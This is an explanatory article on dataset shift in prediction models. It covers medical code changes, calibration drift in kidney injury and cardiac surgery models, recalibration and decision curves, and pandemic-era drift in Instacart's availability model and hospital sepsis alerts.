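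Of the models trained on raw codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. This network moves an old reading towards an average value as time passes, and Nestor and colleagues suggest that handling gaps explicitly in this way may have helped. Training on the previous year alone gets rid of the old codes sooner, but it can't prevent the initial drop in performance, because when the software changes, the previous year's data are all in the old codes. It also discards most of the patients. If the models use clinical concepts instead of raw codes, patients from before 2008 remain useful examples.

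A random split hides this because the training set then includes patients from both systems. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 under a random split but averaged 0.76 over the real test years, with wide variation from year to year. With concepts, it scored 0.86 under a random split and averaged 0.85 over the real test years. A researcher with only the public data would have seen just the 0.04 difference between the representations under a random split, and might reasonably have decided that grouping codes by hand was not worth the effort.

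### Can a pretrained model replace the experts?

Making the groups by hand takes a lot of work, and the Boston groups fit only the Boston database. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* notes that such remedies also depend on knowing or assuming what caused the shift, and it tests algorithms meant to work without that knowledge. Another possibility is to train a model on a large number of records to learn which codes have similar meanings.

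In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tried this with records from Stanford's hospitals. They first trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the codes in a patient's next day of records from those of earlier days. This step, called pretraining, needs no outcome labels and can use all patients. They then froze the network, used it to summarise each patient as 800 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each outcome. The comparison model was a logistic regression on simple indicators of which codes appeared in the patient's record and how recently. Both models were trained on data from 2009 to 2012 and tested on admissions up to 2021.

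After five to nine years, the average decay in AUROC was 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the count-based one. These averages cover only long stays and transfers to intensive care, the tasks on which ranking had clearly got worse. For transfers, the decay by 2017–2021 was 3.3% for the pretrained model and 8.0% for the count-based one. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model decayed more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. The results for calibration were mixed.

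The pretrained model still used expert grouping. Stanford had already translated its records into OMOP, a common data model that gives the same concept the same code across hospitals and systems. Guo and colleagues also added the broader categories above each code for the pretrained model, so a record of H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) also counted as H61.2 (impacted earwax) and H61 (other disorders of the external ear). Some of the pretrained model's advantage may come from these categories.

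A pretrained model has much the same problem as the random forest in 2008 when hospitals don't share a vocabulary. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, pretrained a model at a children's hospital in Toronto and applied it to adults at the Boston hospital. The model had no vocabulary entry for 69.8% of the Boston events, so it dropped them. Its best version still averaged 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for a model pretrained in Boston. The two hospitals differ in their patients as well as their codes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the codes.

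*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment from Toronto, isolated the effect of renaming. It kept the patients, dates and outcomes the same and changed only the names of the recorded events, from OMOP's terms to the hospital's own. The two sets of descriptions had only two entries in common. The model uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Across 74 tasks it averaged 0.884 with the familiar names and 0.848 with the new ones. A model pretrained on the new names reached 0.873. When the researchers assigned random numbers to each description instead, the average with the new names was 0.780. Using the descriptions' meanings therefore closed 0.068 of the 0.093 gap between random numbers and pretraining on the new names.

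This comes closer than the other methods to automating the experts' work, but it would not have helped a hospital on the day of a software change. Although the pretrained network stayed fixed, the logistic regressions on top of it were fitted to patients recorded under the new names, and a hospital would first have to collect records of such patients.

Text does not always improve on codes either. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), pretraining on the names of codes made predictions worse, because the model memorised the names and could complete them from their first few fragments, a trivial task that taught it little about patients. *PORTER* avoids this problem by predicting whole events rather than pieces of text. Another approach builds the hierarchy of diagnosis codes into the model. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR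 Foundation Models* (2026) reports consistent gains from this over treating each code as an unrelated symbol. A hierarchy represented as a graph transferred better to another dataset than one added to the sequence of codes.

### When the categories themselves change

The 2008 software change gave old measurements new code numbers, which an expert could match to the old ones. The next big change in Boston's codes, in October 2015, was harder to undo. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes they use to record diagnoses. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to about 68,000, so many old categories were split or redrawn.

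*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) examined the effect on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study accompanied an investigation by the news site STAT and used MIMIC-IV, a successor database that covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. The companies Epic and Dascena sold sepsis models whose inner workings were secret, so the researchers built their own from the published lists of features. The Dascena list contains six vital signs and age. The Epic list has more than 40 entries, including laboratory results, medication orders and nine chronic illnesses identified by diagnosis codes.

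The researchers trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on later ones, using a recurrent neural network (which processes the hours of a stay in order) and logistic regression. They then repeated the exercise with the Epic features but without the diagnosis codes. These are the AUROCs:

| Features and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic list, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
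| Epic list without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena list, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Epic list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

With the full Epic list, the neural network's score fell by 0.204 and ended close to the level of guessing. Without the diagnosis codes it fell by 0.045, so the codes account for about three quarters of the loss. Under a random split over all years, the codes had barely improved the score, which was 0.787 with them and 0.783 without. A developer using that split would have preferred the Epic list to the Dascena list, which scored 0.764, although the Dascena list was far better by 2017–2019.

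Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of the decay. But in their results, logistic regression's performance fell by almost the same amount with the codes (0.080) as without them (0.082). The two models may differ because of how they handle columns that are empty in training. For five of the nine illnesses, including diabetes and high blood pressure, the paper's feature list gives only codes from the new revision, so those columns would have been zero for every training patient and could become non-zero only in 2015. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives such a column no weight. The neural network rescales its inputs by how much they varied in training, which can make the first non-zero value enormous. If this is what happened, the way the researchers built the features caused part of the neural network's fall to 0.525, and translating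 the codes would have prevented much of it.

The result also doesn't show how the commercial products performed. Yang and colleagues say their models only approximate those products, and they did not consider retraining, which a hospital might well have done.

Insurance data give a better idea of the problems that remain after old diagnosis codes are converted to new ones. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, predicted heart failure and stroke in American patients with coronary artery disease. They converted all old codes with the official conversion tables and kept only the first three characters, which stand for broad categories. Even so, a model trained on patients up to 2013 lost accuracy slowly at first and then quickly between October and December 2015. Conversion tables cannot fully correct for the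 change, because 27% of the diagnosis codes have a convoluted mapping to the new revision and 3% have none, according to the paper. Shortening the codes did no harm in itself, since models with three-character codes performed at least as well as models with full codes.

The coding change is still detectable when codes are merged into very broad groups. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, merged the old and new codes of 239,246 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV into chapters such as "diseases of the circulatory system". They trained models to predict death in hospital on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year. Models did best on years from the same side of the coding change as their training year. The years also formed two groups based on their features, 2008–2013 and 2015–2019,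 with a transition between them.

The researchers found a statistically significant match between the grouping of years by features and the grouping by model performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a slow drift would also divide twelve consecutive years into an early group and a late one. The dates in MIMIC-IV are also uncertain by up to a year. The researchers say this may have made the break look sharper than it was, but their conclusions held when they used three-year periods instead.

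### A change in the records or a change in the patients

The same study found that the relation between some chapters and death had changed, which is concept shift. Redrawing the categories can cause such a shift even when the patients stay the same. Suppose a chapter contains 900 patients with a 2% risk of death and 100 with a 20% risk, so its death rate is (18 + 20)/1,000 = 3.8%. If a new revision moves the 100 high-risk patients to another chapter, the rate falls to 2%, although no patient's risk has changed. Mortality across all chapters also stays the same, as it did in Boston.

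When a quantity that normally changes slowly jumps suddenly, the records have probably changed rather than the patients. After October 2015, the recorded frequency of chronic ischaemic heart disease roughly doubled or more in the insurance data of Lee and colleagues. A chronic disease cannot become twice as common that quickly. A hospital that notices such a jump should look for a new coding rule before it retrains its model, because correctly translating between the old and new codes lets it keep its old data. Business data have a similar problem with short-lived identifiers.

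Other changes in Boston were real, so no translation could have reversed them. Between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, the number of screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, and the number of swabs fell by 57%. Staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, mostly during the daytime. This affected the label as well as the features. The definition of sepsis that Yang and colleagues used requires a suspected infection, which appears in the records only when doctors order both antibiotics and a culture. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Patients may have fallen ill as early as before but been tested later.

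Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships may also have changed its mix of patients and its practices. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes part of the models' decline to an influx of suburban patients after such deals, including one with Lahey Health in 2019. The Lahey deal came at the very end of the study data, so it cannot explain much of a decline that began years earlier.

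How much a real change matters depends on what the model predicts. Yang and colleagues also trained neural networks on raw codes from 2008–2010 to predict death in intensive care and stays of three days or more. By 2017–2019, the AUROC for death had risen from 0.745 to 0.777, even though the features were item numbers of the kind that had failed badly in 2008. For long stays, it had fallen from 0.661 to 0.564. Raw codes are safe to use as long as nobody changes them. But the length of a stay depends on when staff decide to move a patient out of the unit as well as on how ill the patient is, and a change in those decisions can make a model less accurate even if its features keep their names.

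## Kidney injury prediction in US veterans' hospitals: good ranking, wrong probabilities

The software change in Boston mainly damaged ranking, because the models lost features they relied on. Models can also keep ranking patients equally well for years while their predicted risks become less accurate. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models that did this. They predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. The researchers trained them on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and applied them unchanged to admissions from the next nine years.

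*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the study as an example of calibration drift. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the share of admissions with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The patient population got older, more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes, and use of various medications increased.

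### Which models drifted less

Overprediction varied across the seven models. It grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, which also remained calibrated over ranges of probability that covered more of the admissions. Davis and colleagues strongly link the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between model types coincided with a change in how strongly individual features were associated with the outcome.

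*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis from the same project, adds a second outcome, death within 30 days of admission. The models' ranking of patients again held steady while their calibration got worse. The random forest and the neural network drifted less than most of the regressions, but a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on large coefficients did about as well as the random forest. All three were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

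One possible reason is that an ordinary logistic regression adds up a fixed contribution from each feature. Where the true relation is curved, its errors may cancel out over the training patients but not over a different mix of patients. A random forest can follow the curve more closely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the penalised regression has the same form as the ordinary one. Tree models also aren't always better calibrated. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees gave predictions that were somewhat too extreme.

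### How a falling base rate produces overprediction

Let π be the overall rate of kidney injury, also called the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a patient with features x (the chance of an injury divided by the chance of none) are

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under pure label shift, in which p(x|y) stays the same, only the second bracket changes. The correction multiplies the odds in every prediction by the ratio of its new value to its old one, which is

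[0.062 / 0.938] / [0.077 / 0.923] = 0.0661 / 0.0834 = 0.79

A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The corrected odds are 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.198, which is a risk of 0.198 / 1.198 = 16.5%. By the same calculation, a predicted 5% becomes 4.0%.

The model's average prediction does fall a little without any correction, because fewer of the new patients are high-risk cases. Let m₁ be the average prediction for patients who go on to have an injury and m₀ the average for those who don't. If the model was calibrated at the start and the rate then falls from π to π′, the average prediction falls by only

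(π − π′) × (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose m₁ is 17% and m₀ is 7%, a plausible gap for a model with an AUROC of 0.75. The injury rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the average prediction falls by only 0.15 points, from 7.7% to 7.55%, so the model now predicts about 22% too many injuries. Its AUROC has not changed, because scores are distributed as before both among patients with an injury and among those without one.

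Label shift alone does not fully explain the changes in the veterans' records. If the only change had been fewer injuries, risk factors such as diabetes should have become slightly rarer, because they are more common among patients with an injury. Instead, they became more common while injuries became rarer, so the relation between features and outcome must have changed too. A correction based on the two overall injury rates would therefore probably have been too small.

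The base rate also has to match the model's definition of the outcome. The CDC's *Trends in Incidence Rate of Acute Kidney Injury by Diagnosis Code* reports that newly diagnosed kidney injury among veterans rose from 80 per 1,000 patient-years in 2007 to 242 in 2022. That analysis counts diagnosis codes and includes only veterans who had been hospitalised with the condition at least once. Adjusting the model to follow that trend would have raised its predictions, which were already too high.

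If the base rate matters most, a model should stay calibrated where the rate is steady. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital acquired acute kidney injury* provides a small test of this from the pandemic. The rate of kidney injury barely changed, from 13.7% in an initial group of patients to 13.8% in the Delta wave and 14.4% in the Omicron wave. Neither ranking nor calibration got significantly worse, but the estimated calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.08 and then 0.12. The confidence interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the study was too small to rule out a real decline in calibration.

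### Heart surgery: fewer deaths and higher predictions

EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, had much larger errors in its predicted risks. Its developers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the share EuroSCORE predicted would die rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

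The gap between predicted and actual death rates grew by 3.3 percentage points. The falling death rate accounts for only 1.3 points, and rising predictions account for the other 2.0. The model predicted higher risks because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. A base-rate correction doesn't adjust for the rise in predictions. It would multiply the odds by 0.67, lowering a prediction of 7.6% to 5.3%, which is still almost twice the death rate.

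The developers replaced the model in 2012 with EuroSCORE II. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* reports that they reassessed the features and their weights using 22,381 patients from 43 countries. In *Is the EuroSCORE II reliable to estimate operative mortality among octogenarians?*, which covers 7,161 patients of all ages, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.77 for the old model and 1.10 for the new one. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* reports that the new model underestimated deaths at a Dutch hospital, where 2.4% of patients died and the median prediction was 1.6%. This is weak evidence of underestimation, because a few very high-risk patients pull the average prediction above the median.

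A model refitted on data from many countries can still be wrong for a particular hospital. At a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, 7.9% of 1,486 patients died between 2019 and early 2026, while EuroSCORE II predicted 3.1%. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* finds that the model predicted too few deaths in every full year. The error had no significant trend, so it reflected a difference between places, not drift. An early version of EuroSCORE came closer: deaths were 1.5 times the number it predicted, compared with 2.5 times for EuroSCORE II. The early version gives higher predictions, which happened to suit a hospital with more deaths.

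### New intercept, new slope or full refit

Analysts can repair a model's probabilities without retraining it. They convert each old prediction p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a line to recent patients with known outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The smallest adjustment fixes b at 1 and estimates only the intercept a, which multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same factor. This is enough when the odds are all too high or too low by a common factor. The base-rate correction is a special case, with a = ln(0.79) = −0.23 for the kidney models. Unlike that formula, estimating a from recent patients brings the average prediction into line with the observed rate whatever caused the gap.

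A new intercept cannot correct the spread of the predictions. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a calibration slope below 1 means a model's predictions are too extreme at both ends. Suppose a model predicts 90% for patients whose true risk is 75%, and 10% for those whose true risk is 25%. The average prediction may be right, so changing the intercept a alone would not help. The predictions have log-odds of 2.20 and −2.20, and the true risks have log-odds of 1.10 and −1.10, so a slope of b = 0.5 corrects both groups. In the readmission study, the tree models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93 and would have needed a much milder correction.

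Neither repair changes the order of the patients, provided b is positive, and neither can separate two patients who have the same old prediction. Suppose one patient has a predicted risk of 20% because of diabetes and another because of a drug that harms the kidneys. Doctors then learn to give the drug more safely, and the second patient's risk falls to 10% while the first patient's stays at 20%. A formula that uses only the old prediction would still give both patients the same risk. To correct this, the hospital has to refit the model, estimating the weight of every feature again from recent data. Refitting takes far more cases than estimating one or two numbers.

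Hospitals can have too few cases even to check calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At a rate of 6.2%, it takes about 3,200 admissions to observe 200 kidney injuries. Davis and colleagues recommend that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift as well as updating every year or two. In a later comparison, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) used statistical tests to decide on updates, and found that logistic regression, random forests and neural networks needed updates of different sizes at different times.

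Whether recalibration fixes the error also depends on its cause. *Against reflexive recalibration* compares two calculators of prostate cancer risk. One was developed from a screening trial in which all participants were asked about family history. The other was developed from clinical records, where doctors may note a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive. Family history therefore carries a different weight in each model, and a new intercept would not correct that weight.

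Recalibration can do harm if using the model has lowered the outcome rate. Suppose staff give extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and this halves one group's risk from 20% to 10%. The model now appears to overpredict. If the hospital recalibrates it to 10%, staff stop giving the extra care and the risk goes back to 20%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes simulations of models for death and kidney injury in which retraining on data affected by the models' use gave worse results than the original models. This effect can't explain the drift in the VA study of kidney injury, which tested its models on past records.

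### When wrong probabilities leave decisions unchanged

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found changes in calibration that did not seem to matter in practice. The researchers, most of whom worked for the software company Dedalus HealthCare, built models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals and tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 at one and from 2019 to 2021 at the other. AUROC did not change significantly for any model. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the first hospital and slightly for sepsis at the second, but not for kidney injury at either. They suspect the difference arose because they identified kidney injury mainly from laboratory values and the other two from diagnosis codes, which depend on coding habits.

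They measured usefulness with decision curve analysis, which asks whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and so counts an unnecessary treatment as a ninth of the value of a necessary one. More generally, for a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

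where N is the number of patients, TP is the number above the threshold who have the outcome and FP is the number above it who do not. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Analysts calculate the net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare the model's curve with those for treating everybody and treating nobody. The German team compared the curves from different years and found no significant differences at the thresholds that matter to clinicians.

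This is compatible with the drift in the VA hospitals, because an error in a probability changes a decision only if it moves the patient across the threshold. Suppose doctors act at 10% and the kidney model's odds need to be multiplied by 0.79. A prediction of 12.3% then means a true risk of 10%, so the doctors act wrongly only on predictions between 10% and 12.3%. Those patients have true risks between 8.1% and 10%, close enough to the threshold that acting makes little difference. For a true risk of 9%, the net benefit of acting is 0.09 − 0.91/9 = −0.011. If one patient in twenty falls in this band, the total loss is equivalent to about one missed case per 1,800 patients. EuroSCORE's error was much larger. If its odds in 2011 were too high by the same factor for everyone, a prediction of 10% meant a true risk of about 4%, and the loss per patient from acting at that threshold would be more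 than six times as large.

The German models also had less opportunity to become miscalibrated. The researchers had trained them on one case for every five controls, although only about 2% of patients had delirium or sepsis. This artificial label shift makes raw predictions far too high. The researchers corrected it before the test with Platt scaling, which estimates a new intercept and slope, and they followed the models for three or four years instead of nine. Calibration at the first hospital was off mainly at high probabilities, above the alert thresholds for delirium and sepsis, which were below 3%.

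The researchers also adjusted the data so that every year had the same incidence before comparing the curves, to keep differences in incidence from distorting the comparison. But this removes the effect that Davis and colleagues found most important. Under pure label shift, the share of cases that score above a fixed threshold stays the same, and so does the share of non-cases. With incidence equalised as well, the net benefit is the same every year by construction, however far the base rate has fallen.

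A low threshold also gives false alarms little weight. At the first hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%, so the number of alerts per sepsis case rose from about seven to about ten. With a threshold of 2.67%, a false alarm counts as 1/36 of a detected case, so 49 more false alarms per 1,000 patients offset only 1.3 detected cases. Nurses who have to answer the alerts may think false alarms should count for more, particularly if they begin to ignore the alerts.

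A falling base rate also put more false positives on a list that VA staff used. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans. The average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among the highest-scoring tenth, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which added an estimated 18,288 false positives.

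Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with 19 features whose distributions had changed, such as office visits and telehealth use. Yet when they retrained the model without those features, it drifted just as much. The fall in the outcome rate explains the drift better. In 2016 the top tenth contained 48.4% of all veterans who had the outcome. If that share had stayed the same while the outcome rate fell to 2.97%, then 0.484 × 2.97 / 10 = 14.4% of the top tenth would have had the outcome, which is almost exactly what happened. Recalibration would not have changed the list, because the VA always flagged the top tenth. If it had flagged everyone above a fixed risk, recalibration would have made the list shorter.

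## Spring 2020: grocery availability predictions and sepsis alerts

The kidney injury models drifted slowly, and researchers measured the drift in past records. In March and April 2020, models in daily use lost accuracy within weeks. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) describes one at Instacart, an American company whose workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders from grocery stores. Instacart doesn't own the stock, so the model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given store. From mid-March these estimates became increasingly inaccurate, and a related measure fell from 93% to 61%.

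### Empty shelves or wrong predictions?

Vanian calls this measure the "accuracy of a metric used to evaluate how many items are found", which could mean either the model's accuracy or the share of items that shoppers found. The company's own accounts suggest the latter. In Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf describes a "found rate" that was usually above 90% before the pandemic and dropped to 60% in late March. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* also reports that the share of ordered items found dropped by nearly 30%, but dates the drop to the beginning of March.

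A found rate of 61% doesn't give the model's error rate, because customers may have been ordering goods that the model correctly rated as scarce. To separate model error from shortages, an analyst would compare the found rate with the average predicted probability for the same items. An average of 61% would mean the predictions were right on average, while an average still at 93% would mean the model was overestimating availability by 32 percentage points. Instacart's accounts don't include this average, but in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, the company acknowledges that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, so model error was part of the problem.

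This was concept shift. Because customers had stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, the same product in the same store on the same weekday was much less likely to be on the shelf. Better predictions could help keep customers from ordering items that were out of stock. Suppose 60 of every 100 ordered items are in stock 95% of the time and the other 40 only 10% of the time. The found rate is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%. If the company hides the 40 scarce items, the found rate rises to 95% without any new stock, but customers no longer get the four scarce items that shoppers would have found. Instacart describes this as a trade-off between selection and found rate.

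### Shorter histories and more frequent runs

Instacart began running the model every hour. It had previously run every three hours according to Vanian, or every two according to VentureBeat, whose figure matches the company's statement that it doubled the rate. The company also cut the shopping history the model used from 30 days to a week, and in some cases to three days, though Vanian reports a new limit of ten days. Engineers adjusted the model's settings and more than doubled the number of products it covered.

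The length of the history matters even for a simple average. Suppose an item was available 95% of the time until three days ago and has been available 10% of the time since. Its average availability is 86.5% over the past 30 days, 59% over the past week and 10% over the past three days. Only the three-day average matches current availability, but if shoppers look for the item twice a day, it uses just six observations, compared with 60 over 30 days. For an item in stock half the time, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 20 percentage points with six observations and 6 with 60.

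The found rate was about 85% in early June, according to Vanian, and Schaaf later put it above 90% again. The recovery had causes besides the model. Instacart had also added stores' purchase limits to its app, marked items as likely to be out of stock and improved its suggestions for replacements, and the shelves may have filled up again.

Instacart could also respond without retraining the model, by changing the predicted probability below which it hid an item. Staff can change this threshold at once, whereas a model's estimates adapt only after many new observations. The company built separate thresholds for different retailers, locations and product categories. Changing a threshold would not help if the model ranked the scarce items above the plentiful ones.

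Instacart later replaced the model with one that uses long and short histories together. In *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability*, Instacart describes its three components:

- The general score is the item's usual availability. The system looks for the most local and recent sample that contains enough observations. For bananas, a week of data from one store may be enough, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of data from the whole country.
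- The trending score comes from an XGBoost model that takes the general score as an input and estimates how far availability has moved from it, using observations from the past half day to 30 days.
- The real-time score starts from the latest observation. If a shopper has just reported an item missing, the system uses past restocking times to estimate when it will return.

The real-time component covers only items with an observation in the past ten hours, about 1% of the total. Running the model less often for the others cut computing costs by about 80%. Instacart reports that the new design performed better than the old model in an online experiment, but does not report how it would have performed in March 2020.

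### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used the sepsis model sold by Epic. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. At Michigan, a score of 6 triggered an alert. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital switched the alerts off.

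Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the alerts as spurious. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision. They attribute the false alarms to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, but the mechanism they describe is that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection. COVID-19 also causes fever, so many patients now had a fever without having bacterial sepsis.

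In an invented example, 100 patients have a fever and rapid breathing, and 10 of them develop bacterial sepsis. A calibrated model gives each of them a score of 10. Then 150 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same signs, and 3 of them develop bacterial sepsis. The true risk is now 13/250 = 5.2%, which is below the alert threshold, but the model still gives everyone a score of 10. Nurses receive 250 alerts instead of 100, and the number of alerts per case of sepsis rises from 10 to about 19.

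The letter gives no figures for how many alerts were false. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
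|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains less than half of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%, and the actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients with high scores or from higher scores among the usual kinds of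 patient.

Some of those additional alerts may have been correct warnings of serious illness. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert can be of little use, though, if nurses already know that the patient is very ill or if the hospital's response to an alert is designed for bacterial infections.

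The Epic model had also performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic. MedCity News (2021) reports that it raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients and detected only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed. *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* (Digital Health Insights) reports that it missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases and links this poor performance to the pandemic, but the data came from 2018 and 2019, so COVID-19 cannot have caused it. The hospital therefore probably lost little when it switched the alerts off.

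### Southampton: more false alarms, higher precision

The Southampton admission model's AUROC fell by only 0.03 in the pandemic weeks. Duckworth and colleagues found no significant fall in the first weeks of March, although the mix of patients had already changed. When they set the model to catch 75% of admissions in both periods, the decline appeared entirely as false alarms, which were patients the model predicted would be admitted but who went home.

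Average precision still rose with the admission rate, and an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 of 1,000 arriving patients need admission. The model catches 225 of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 700, or 140 patients, so its precision is 225/365 = 62%. If 440 of the next 1,000 patients need admission, the model catches 330. Even if it wrongly flags 25% of the other 560, again 140 patients, its precision rises to 330/470 = 70%. A hospital that tracked only precision would conclude that the model had improved, even though it wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who didn't need admission.

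Some features may have limited the drop in the model's performance because they carried information about the new disease. Before the hospital added a COVID-19 category to its records, staff often entered the main complaint as "unwell adult", which gives little indication of a patient's risk. They recorded signs such as very low blood oxygen in a more detailed field, the triage discriminator. The model's predictions came to depend less on the main complaint and more on the discriminator and the vital signs.

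### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, followed models for longer. They predicted deaths around non-cardiac surgery at a university hospital in Munich from information available before the operation. One XGBoost model used only patients from before the pandemic. The researchers built a second after adding patients from the first wave, April and May 2020. These are the AUROCs:

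| Period | Patients | Deaths | Old model | Model with first-wave data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | |
| April–May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | |
| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| October 2020–May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| June–October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

The old model recovered most of its lost performance without being updated. The change in the patients had partly reversed by then, as emergencies rose from 18.0% of cases to 22.8% in the first wave, then fell back to 18.3% over the summer. Other changes lasted, such as anaesthetists taking more care to record a standard grade of patients' health before surgery. The share of missing grades fell from 29% before the pandemic to 15% by the end of the study.

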